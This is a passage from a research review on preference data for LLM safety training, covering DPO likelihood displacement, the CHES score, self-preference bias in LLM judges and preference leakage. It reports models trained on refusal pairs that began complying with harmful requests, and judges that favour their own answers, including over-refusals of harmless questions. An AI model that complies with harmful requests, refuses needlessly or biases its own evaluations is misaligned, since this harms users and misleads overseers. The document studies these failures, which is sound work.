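| Zephyr-7B (after SFT only) | 8.1 | 13.7 | 20.8 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 |

After Zephyr had trained on the UltraFeedback answers, a second round of training on its own answers raised its score to 33.3, while a second round on UltraFeedback reached only 23.8. The proposed explanation is that a model needs varied outside examples until its own answers are good enough to learn from. For a similar reason, the Apertus developers trained their largest model off-policy before training it on-policy.

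Prompting a model to refuse can also bring back the style differences that using the model's own answers was meant to avoid. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that a model given written safety principles falls back on short, cautious answers with little variety. *EOPSA* (2026) finds that such instructions change the style so much that irrelevant words dilute the safety signal. A pair of one prompted refusal and one unprompted answer could therefore be easy to tell apart by style, even though the same model wrote both.

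Training on outside text does not always cause the same harm. *Index SLM Technical Report* explains that its team dropped human-written refusals because the model assigned them very low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. In *More is Less*, by contrast, outside answers made models comply too often. Training on outside answers seems to make the result less predictable, and whether the model then refuses or complies too often probably depends on what those answers contain.

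*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used only on-policy pairs for multilingual safety training of Apertus. Of 58,272 pairs, 53,184 had harmless prompts, with a helpful answer chosen over an unnecessary refusal. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) instead trained a reward model on pairs of answers generated by five open models for variety. It filtered the answers so that every chosen one was safe and every rejected one was either unsafe or an unnecessary refusal. Because the label depends on what an answer contains, and any of the five models can supply either the chosen or the rejected answer, recognising which model wrote an answer should help much less in predicting its label.

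## Pairs of refusals that make a model refuse less

Wang and colleagues got their safest models by training each one on its own answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had earlier used the same kind of data in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained two fairly safe models to prefer refusals among their own answers, but both began to comply with harmful requests they had previously refused.

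### How the refusal rates fell

The researchers had Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to 435 requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should decline. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, a general-purpose reward model picked the winner, though picking at random gave similar results. Training was a single pass of DPO on about 370 of the requests.

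| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Average change in log-probability of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

These refusal rates are for the training requests, but refusals fell by similar amounts on the requests held back for testing. No pair favoured compliance over refusal, so the usual tension between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the drop.

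In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. For example, one request was for an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama refused to write such an email in the chosen answer and refused to help with a pyramid scheme in the rejected one. In both, it offered to help with something else. After training, the model wrote the email.

The last column of the table suggests likelihood displacement, in which the probability of chosen answers falls during training. The DPO loss allows this. If a refusal is 50 tokens long, a fall of 48 in its log-probability makes each token about 2.6 times less likely on average. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. They suspect that it is often benign on ordinary chat prompts, which have many acceptable answers.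 In mathematics, almost any displacement does harm because only a few answers are correct.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

To find the cause, the researchers reduced the problem to one prompt and one-word answers. They asked a model whether a given statement was something it would say. After supervised fine-tuning on such questions, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one word as the chosen answer and another as the rejected one. They did this ten times for each pair of words, with different prompts, and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose.

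When OLMo-1B, a small model from Ai2, was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the largest drop in the probability of "No" during training was from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over the eight usable runs. Although both answers in the pair were negative, the model for a while answered "Yes". Five steps into training, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three fastest-rising tokens in every run.

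The reversal did not last. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to lowercase "no" with a leading space, which the model treats as a separate token. At step 100, two such variants were still the most likely tokens. The effect was also weaker in the other models. When Gemma-2B learned the same preference, "yes" or "Yeah" was among the fastest-rising tokens in only a few of the ten runs. For Llama-3-8B, the comparable preference was "Sure" over "Yes", and words such as "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained early in some runs before "Sure" recovered. The experiment shows that displacement can reverse a model's answer in a very simple setting, but not that the reversal is permanent. The refusal experiment lasted only about 12 updates, so it is unclear how more training would have affected refusal rates.

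Displacement was harmless when the preferred and rejected words had opposite meanings. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", much of the probability of "Yes" moved to other spellings of "yes".

### Why similar answers cause it

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. It also stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary, called an unembedding. A token's score is the dot product of the two, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. When DPO trains on a pair of one-token answers, it moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The score of any token *z* therefore changes in proportion to

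$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

where *W* is a token's unembedding and the angle brackets denote a dot product. Here is an invented example with two dimensions. The first runs from negative to positive meaning, and the second records how common and casual a word is. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 2).

| Token | Vector | Change in score for a full step | Probability before | Probability after half a step |
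|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | 0 | 85% | 69% |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, −1) | −5 | 10% | 0.7% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +4 | 5% | 30% |

The model has learned the preference, since "No" is now about 100 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times. But both words are negative, so subtracting their vectors removes most of what they have in common. The remainder points towards common, casual and slightly more positive words, a description that fits "Yes" better than "No". In the real Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" had a component of only 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it.

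The example leaves out that training also adjusts the token vectors, which tends to make the chosen word more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that if only those vectors could change, the chosen word would never become less likely in the one-prompt case. This counts against Ren and Sutherland's earlier explanation, the "squeezing effect", in which pushing down a rejected answer moves its probability to whatever was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland analysed a model with a fixed hidden embedding, where the upward push on the chosen answer outweighs the squeeze.

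For longer answers, the same reasoning applies to all of the model's parameters at once. Let *g_w* be the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the log-probability of the chosen answer fastest, and *g_l* the same for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves along *g_w* − *g_l*, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

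The first term directly makes the chosen answer more likely. The second is the side effect of making the rejected answer less likely, and it is large when the two answers depend on the same features of the model. If the second term is larger than the first, the chosen answer becomes less likely.

Other pairs in the dataset can add to the problem. In their analysis of one-token answers, the researchers show that a pair lowers the probability of a chosen answer if it marks the same answer as rejected for another prompt. Refusals reuse stock phrases, so "I can't help with that" could easily be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. This may have contributed to the fall in refusal rates, although the analysis does not cover whole sentences.

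### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues turned this analysis into a measure that a developer can compute before training, by running the target model once over the data. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let *S_w* be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings at every token position in the chosen answer, and *S_l* the sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

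The formula has the same form as the previous one but with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts more displacement. The score is an approximation because it sets every coefficient to 1, while in the full theory each product of two embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2. On average, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets the researchers checked.

Suppose the chosen answer has two tokens and a summed embedding of (2, 0), so that ‖*S_w*‖² is 4. The table gives scores for three possible rejected answers compared with it. The last column computes the score with per-token averages instead of sums.

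| Rejected answer | Tokens | Summed embedding | Dot product with (2, 0) | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (−1, 1) | −2 | −6 | −1.5 |
| B | 2 | (1.5, 1) | 3 | −1 | −0.25 |
| C | 4 | (3, 1) | 6 | 2 | −0.25 |

Answer A points away from the chosen answer and gets a low score. Answer C scores highest, but only because it is longer. Each of its tokens points as far in the direction of the chosen answer as each of B's, but it has twice as many, so B and C would tie if the score used averages. Real models behave in much the same way. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings of different answers were positive, so nearly every extra token in the rejected answer raises the score. A filter based on the raw score would therefore mostly keep pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, and would teach the model to write longer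 answers.

The researchers tested the raw score on UltraFeedback and on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human preferences. They ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. The probability of the chosen answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two other measures of similarity, one based on the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and one based on only the final hidden embeddings, did not predict this. The researchers did not include the difference in length in the comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the raw score's success came from length alone.

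### Filtering, imitation and outside answers

For the refusal experiment, the researchers used the length-normalised score. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, as the theory predicts. The researchers then tried three remedies. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. The second kept all the pairs and added an imitation term to the loss, −λ log π_θ(*y_w*|*x*), which directly rewards the model for making the chosen answer likely. The third replaced the model's own answers with answers to the same requests from a varied set of other models. Human raters had already labelled these answers as refusals or non-refusals, so every pair could have one of each.

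| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rise, larger than with the imitation term |
| DPO with imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on human-labelled outside answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |

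Filtering raised refusal rates even though the chosen refusals still became far less likely. Presumably their probability shifted to other refusals. A drop in the probability of the chosen answers is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. A developer would also need to sample answers from the trained model and count the refusals.

Filtering also worked when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The limit may be this low because few pairs contained one refusal and one compliant response. If Llama refused at its usual rate while writing the pairs, and more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, then at most about 9% contained one of each. Any larger selection would have to include pairs with two refusals or two compliant responses.

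However, the filter kept only 5% of the 370 pairs, or about 18. At the published batch size of 32, that is enough for one update, compared with 12 for the full dataset. The filter might look good partly because training was so short. Razin and colleagues report no run on a random 5%, which would have tested this. But they did train separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, and each kind lowered refusal rates about as much as the full dataset. By the same rough count, Llama's pairs of non-refusals would have supplied only about three updates, so a short run does not guarantee safety. The outside answers also had an advantage because their learning rate was one-fifth as high; the researchers used the largest rate that was stable for each dataset.

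### What later research has confirmed

Researchers now widely accept that DPO can make chosen answers less likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists this as a known property of the method, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) says the probabilities of both answers tend to fall towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links the problem to pairs of similar answers. Its example of the danger comes from the original paper, in which Gemma refused to plan a terrorist group's infiltration of a government agency but complied after DPO. Repeating that example is not an independent test, and the evidence that this displacement lowers refusal rates still seems to rest mainly on the two small models of 2024.

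Adding an imitation term appears to work well. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the probability of chosen answers fell little when training included one, but the study did not test whether it would have fallen further without the term.

Displacement can accompany too much refusal as well as too little. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) fine-tuned base models from eight families on general instructions and then ran DPO on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The models became much better at resisting harmful requests, but they also refused more harmless ones. The study plots the likelihood of the chosen answers only for Gemma-2, where it fell markedly during training.

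Cherednichenko and Klypa propose a different loss, also called Suan. Besides the usual reward for widening the gap, it includes a penalty for each answer:

$$\log\cosh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

The penalty is zero when the answer is as likely as it was before training, and it grows as that probability moves in either direction. DPO has no such penalty. Models trained with Suan were nearly as resistant to harmful requests as those trained with DPO and refused fewer harmless ones. The new loss also changes how much weight each pair gets, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers did not test the loss on pairs of refusals.

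### Two findings about a model's own answers

Wang and colleagues found that using a model's own answers gave the lowest attack success rates, but in Razin and colleagues' experiment, doing so reduced refusals, in some cases by half or more. The two studies differ in almost every other respect.

| | Wang and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Six models fine-tuned on general and safety examples | Two released chat models that already refused 74% to 81% of the requests |
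| Choice of answers | Best and worst of several, by reward model | Two answers, with refusals preferred |
| Training | 10,000 pairs, about 3,750 small updates | About 370 pairs, about 12 updates at ten times the learning rate |
| Measure | Share of requests answered with maximum harmfulness | Share of requests refused |
| Comparison | Own answers against other recipes | The same model before and after training |

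The last row removes much of the apparent contradiction. The results tables in *More is Less* give no attack success rate for the models before DPO, so training on their own answers could have made those models less safe than they were at the start and still have been the best of the seven recipes. The difference in measures may also explain part of the contradiction, because a model that stops refusing may give a vague answer that a grader would not score as maximally harmful. But the published examples from Gemma and Llama are detailed attempts to comply, so vague answers are unlikely to account for most of the fall in refusals.

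The most likely explanation for any remaining conflict is how much the two answers differed. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. Two answers will both be refusals 64% of the time, but eight answers will all be refusals only 17% of the time. Taking the best and worst of several answers should therefore produce more pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. The benefit is smaller in practice because models tend to refuse the same requests every time. At Llama's refusal rate, independent attempts would have produced two refusals in 55% of pairs, but over 70% of the actual pairs were two refusals.

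The starting models also matter, because the less often a model refuses, the fewer pairs of refusals it produces. The Brazilian model that Menezes and colleagues trained is an extreme case, because all of its pairs consisted of a refusal and a harmful answer. The chosen refusals became more likely during DPO, as the theory predicts for such different answers.

Only part of this explanation has direct experimental support. Razin and colleagues showed that pairs of two refusals were enough to lower refusal rates in their two models, and that selecting the most dissimilar pairs prevented this. The own-answer pairs in *More is Less* may have avoided the problem because they were more dissimilar, but this is conjecture, since Wang and colleagues do not report how many of those pairs held two refusals. They did find that safety suffered when a classifier could hardly tell chosen answers from rejected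 ones, which fits the conjecture. But their classifier looked for differences between all the chosen answers and all the rejected ones, while CHES compares two answers to the same prompt, so individual pairs can differ sharply even when the classifier finds little difference across the dataset.

The success of the outside answers also suggests that a model doesn't have to have written the text itself, at least when the labels depend on an answer's content, as they did in Nvidia's pairs. A direct test of the conjecture would split one model's own pairs into those with two refusals and those with one, then train separate copies of the model on equal numbers of each.

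## Judges that favour their own writing

In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the judge mainly had to tell refusals from other answers. In most preference data, the judge must decide which of two answers is better overall, and sometimes it wrote one of them. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from others. It is hard to measure because a strong model often does write the better answer, and is then right to choose it.

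### How much of a preference is bias

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 prompts and picks its own 70 times. Independent raters, who do not know which model wrote which answer, pick the judge's answer 60 times. Better quality can explain a 60% win rate, so only the remaining 10 percentage points might be bias.

The excess is a net figure. The judge may have made 10 mistakes, all in its own favour. The excess would be the same if it had made 20 mistakes, picking its own answer in 15 of the 40 cases where the raters preferred the rival's and rejecting its own in 5 of the 60 cases where they preferred it.

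Random error can look like self-preference. If a judge with no favouritism gets 30% of comparisons wrong at random, and its answers deserve to win 30% of the time, it will pick its own answers 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, an apparent bias of 12 points. Rater errors can also inflate the apparent bias. If the raters in the first example mislabel 20% of pairs at random, their 60% corresponds to a true rate of about 67%, and only about 3 points of the excess remain.

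*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) found a real gap of similar size using multiple-choice reading questions with known answers, which removes the problem of unreliable raters. DeepSeek-V3 beat other models 73% of the time by its own verdicts, but the true figure was 66%. Weaker models' verdicts understated their own performance.

### From the 2024 finding to controlled tests

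The best-known early evidence comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 articles, and the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

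The researchers had no independent measure of which summary was better. But they noticed that when two models judged the same pairs, the models' average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so they could not both be right.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check the answers. When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually better. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two solutions was correct, the larger Qwen 2.5 model was right about 97% of the times it chose its own solution. But when its own solution was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

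These figures are compatible because the model's own solution was seldom the wrong one. If its solution is correct in 95 of 100 such pairs and it picks its own in 99, 96% of its self-preferences are justified, but it misses four of its five mistakes. A dataset built this way would have few wrong labels, but they would cluster on the questions the judge cannot answer.

A judge that cannot solve a problem may miss mistakes in anyone's answer, so missing its own is not necessarily favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a baseline that replaces the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same prompt. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, authorship does not explain its votes. Across reruns of four earlier studies, this baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference,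 and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

That average hides a trend, which the table shows for Qwen 2.5 judges on AlpacaEval instructions. Three unrelated models determined which answer was worse.

| Size of judge (parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over votes for other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
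| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge was guessing. The largest made fewer than half as many errors, but more than half of its errors are attributable to its being the author. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to the strong models that developers prefer as judges.

### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, matched answers on quality before asking LLMs to judge them. Twenty models each answered 100 AlpacaEval instructions. The models included a 3-billion-parameter Llama, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 Fast and several DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each one from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as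 equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Three human experts also grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, concentrating on close cases, and their groupings matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs.

Each model then judged equal pairs that contained its own answer, once in each order. A choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. The bias is

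$$\beta = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

where *ρ*_own is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer twice. The baseline *ρ*_null is the share of pairs between two other models in which the judge twice picked an answer that the researchers had designated in advance. The last column of the table gives the judge's accuracy on 100 easy pairs, whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

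| Judge | Picks own answer twice | Baseline | Bias | Accuracy on easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Even models that judged easy pairs accurately could be biased. Four models, including two capable reasoning models, scored close to 50% on those pairs, so their bias figures mean little. They may have struggled to give a one-letter verdict.

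Subtracting the baseline seems to remove less of a judge's general taste in style than Yang and colleagues claim. Their definition includes each outside pair twice, with each answer designated once, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. Subtracting it corrects for indecision, but a judge that likes bulleted lists, and writes more of them than its rivals, would still get a positive score. "Equal quality" also means equal by the standards of GPT-5 and Gemini, so if those two overrate Claude's answers, Claude would appear biased against itself.

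### One answer, eight judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for equal pairs by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight recent models answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

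All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The method inflates the average, because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the others down. If every judge lifts its own answer by *d* places, the measured gap is *d* + *d*/7, so a gap of 1.22 places corresponds to a lift of about 1.07.

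Win rates would have been a misleading measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus first, and its bias was below average. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of competing answers, but still slightly favoured itself. The bias was about half as large, 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated patient consultations.

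The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so the comparison shows that a judge disagrees with the other judges about its own answers, but not which of them is right. Still, there is no obvious reason why all eight would judge their own answers more accurately than the others do.

### Labelling an answer as the judge's own

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections that contained none of their own wording. Ten models each chose 20 story elements, such as events or characters, from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. The models then scored the resulting 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

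Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores. The difference fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each selector was, and excluded two judges. Those two had put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two adjacent scores.

They next paired selections that a judge had scored similarly and showed them again, each with a note attributing it to either the judge itself or "another language model". Half of the notes were false. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the note said it was their own than when it said it was another model's, and the true author made no detectable difference. Six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only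 the second.

The effect was smaller when the models judged full research proposals on a 10-point scale. Labelling a proposal as the model's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Ansari and colleagues instead found that self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when they attached the models' real names to the medical answers. The note "Your own selection" is unambiguous, but a judge that reads "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to know that this is its own name. A label may also matter less when a judge ranks eight visible answers than when it scores one answer alone.

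### Recognition, familiarity or real quality

Strong models often choose their own answers, and much of this raw tendency is explained by those answers being better, as the checkable tasks show. Quality cannot explain why judges disagree about the same answer depending on who wrote it. This disagreement can arise because a model uses the same standards to write answers and to judge them, which Mahbub and Feng call shared belief. Shared belief involves no favouritism, but it still produces wrong labels whenever the standards are wrong.

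According to the recognition explanation, a judge favours a text because it recognises the text as its own. Panickssery and colleagues' fine-tuning results support this, as do the label experiments. In cases where the judge's answer was wrong, Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between recognising an answer and preferring it. They also swapped the explanations attached to two answers, so that the rival's correct choice came with the judge's reasoning. The three stronger judges then became more likely to pick it.

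Under the familiarity explanation, a judge can favour its own writing without recognising it. A language model assigns high probability to text like its own, and it may treat easily predicted text as good text. Wataoka and colleagues, whom Ansari and colleagues cite, found that AI judges rated predictable text higher than human raters did.

The medical rankings allow a comparison of these two explanations because each model had a sibling from the same developer. On average, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so Ansari and colleagues do not separate favouring oneself from favouring a sibling. But combining it with the 1.22-place figure gives a rough estimate that a model ranks its own answer about 1.4 places higher than outsiders do, and its sibling's about 1.2 places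 higher. If recognising its own work were the main cause, the sibling should have gained much less. Familiar wording and shared standards fit better, although a judge might also mistake a sibling's text for its own.

Familiarity cannot explain why an authorship label changes a judge's preference, because the label leaves the text unchanged. Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity on the grounds that judges in their story task did not favour their own writing when authorship was hidden. That evidence is weaker, since a list of someone else's sentences may not be familiar in the relevant way. Self-preference probably has more than one cause, and how much each contributes may vary by task.

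### Which pairs get the wrong label

Self-preference does the most damage to a preference dataset when the judge wrote only one of the two answers and the other is slightly better. If the judge wrote neither answer, self-preference can only favour an answer from a related model. If it wrote both, authorship gives neither an advantage, though the judge might still prefer the answer more typical of its writing.

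UltraFeedback is exposed to this bias because GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models that wrote answers. With four models drawn for each prompt, GPT-4 would have rated its own answer for about 24% of prompts. LLM-jp's pipeline avoids this direct form of the problem because its judge wrote none of the answers. There is a separate risk when the judge is related to the model it helps train.

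In the opening example, at least 10 of the 100 labels are wrong. These errors affect at least 25% of the 40 pairs in which the judge's answer was worse, which are the pairs the target model most needs in order to learn that the judge's way of answering was inferior. The errors also raise the overall preference for the judge's answers from 60% to 70%. In log-odds, that is an increase from 0.41 to 0.85, so training on the judge's labels would about double the reward for whatever features mark the judge's writing.

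The effect of self-preference on refusals depends on how the judge itself responds to sensitive requests. Suppose a dog owner asks how much chocolate is poisonous to a dog. The judge's own answer declines to discuss poisoning, while the other model's answer lists the danger signs and advises calling a vet. If the judge picks its own answer, the target model learns to refuse a harmless and urgent question. A judge that complies too readily would cause the opposite error, for example by choosing its own draft of a phishing email over another model's refusal. In a safety set of 1,193 pairs, the size of LLM-jp's, a judge that wrote one answer in every pair and chose its own 10 percentage points too often would produce about 120 wrong labels.

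When two answers are both refusals and nearly tied, a judge that favours its own writing can still firmly label one as better because of its phrasing. Razin and colleagues showed that training on pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less, so even these apparently harmless labels carry a risk.

A judge that usually states its answers flatly will also tend to mark a flat answer as chosen over a rival's more cautious one, and the target model will learn to stop expressing uncertainty. Judges may prefer confident answers to hedged ones regardless of who wrote them. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists this preference separately as assertiveness bias. It would reinforce self-preference in a judge that writes confidently and counteract it in one that hedges a lot.

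These effects on the target model are inferred. Panickssery and colleagues argued that self-preference would weaken reward models and constitutional AI, and Yang and colleagues advised developers to screen judges before training on their labels. Neither group trained a model on such labels, and none of the other self-preference studies described here measured the effect on safety.

### Hiding the author

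Removing names is not enough, because the bias also appears in blind tests. Given the label experiments, removing them is still a sensible precaution, particularly when a model would otherwise be told in the prompt that it is reviewing its own draft.

Mahbub and Feng also tried to disguise the text by having another model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. All the judges became less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and human raters found the edited versions equal in quality to the originals. The same edits had much less effect when the judge compared two other models' answers. Small changes to the style of code also helped.

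A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers were in its own style, led the judge to choose its own wrong answers more often than before. The two answers now differed in content but not in style, and the judge chose the one it agreed with. No disguise can remove that difference without changing what the answers claim.

### Changing how the judge decides

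Yang and colleagues had the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then gave the overall verdict to the answer that won most of the five. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models, with no reported loss of accuracy on easy pairs. Most of the reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, where the bias fell by 69.9%. The other three averaged a reduction of between 10% and 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. The method needs only a new prompt, but it leaves most of the bias in place.

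Evidence is mixed on whether step-by-step reasoning reduces this bias. Chen and colleagues report that judges chose their own wrong answers less often after writing out long reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found little benefit after controlling for question difficulty, and in Yang and colleagues' test, reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

### Outside judges and panels

A developer can also avoid using a model to judge its own answers. The rough estimate from the medical rankings suggests that replacing it with another model from the same family would achieve little, so the substitute should come from a different family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses panels in which no judge scores its own output, and treats preference for the judge's family as the remaining bias to measure.

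It can be hard for outsiders to tell which models are related. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models that handle both images and text write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions. Models from different developers that were built on Qwen tended to favour each other. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models whose makers had reused parts of its training pipeline. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, for reasons the researchers could not determine.

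A panel dilutes each member's bias. If one of five judges lifts its own answer by 1.4 places and the others are neutral, the answer's average rank improves by only 0.28. Koyama and colleagues measured self-preference as how far a judge's score for its own captions exceeded the average judge's score for them, in standard deviations, after adjusting for each judge's generosity. A panel of five models scored 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone and 3.03 for the most biased single judge.

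The panel's score depended on which models it included. GPT-4o and the most biased judge together scored 1.31, worse than GPT-4o alone, and adding a sixth model to the panel of five raised its score from 0.15 to 0.52. The researchers highlighted the five-model panel because its score was closest to zero, so 0.15 may somewhat understate the bias to expect from a panel. Compared with GPT-4o alone, the panel's agreement with human ratings was slightly higher on one benchmark (56.4 against 56.1) and lower on another (59.0 against 61.5). The researchers also used human ratings to set each model's weight, so the method was partly a form of calibration on human labels.

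Averaging judges' ratings does not remove a preference that all the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes this point with an example in which AI judges' ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. In the medical rankings, an answer twice as long placed 1.31 positions higher on average, a larger effect than self-preference.

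## Judges related to the model they help train

A judge can also favour text written by a model it helped train. If GPT-4o writes the example answers used to train a small model, that model picks up some of GPT-4o's habits. GPT-4o may then rate the small model's answers more highly than an unrelated judge would. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

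### Data generator, student and judge

In the study, a data generator writes answers to a set of prompts, a student trains on those answers, and a judge scores the student's answers to new prompts. Preference leakage occurs when a link between the generator and the judge raises the student's score above what an equally capable, unrelated judge would give.

The generator and the judge are most closely related when they are the same model. They are related by inheritance when a developer made one by fine-tuning the other or by training it on the other's output. They are most loosely related when they are different models from the same family, such as two versions of GPT, which share a design and much of their training data.

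For the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from the base versions because the chat versions might already have learned from other models' text. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

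### Computing the leakage score

The score compares two judges' verdicts on their two students. These are the win rates for the Mistral students on AlpacaEval.

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
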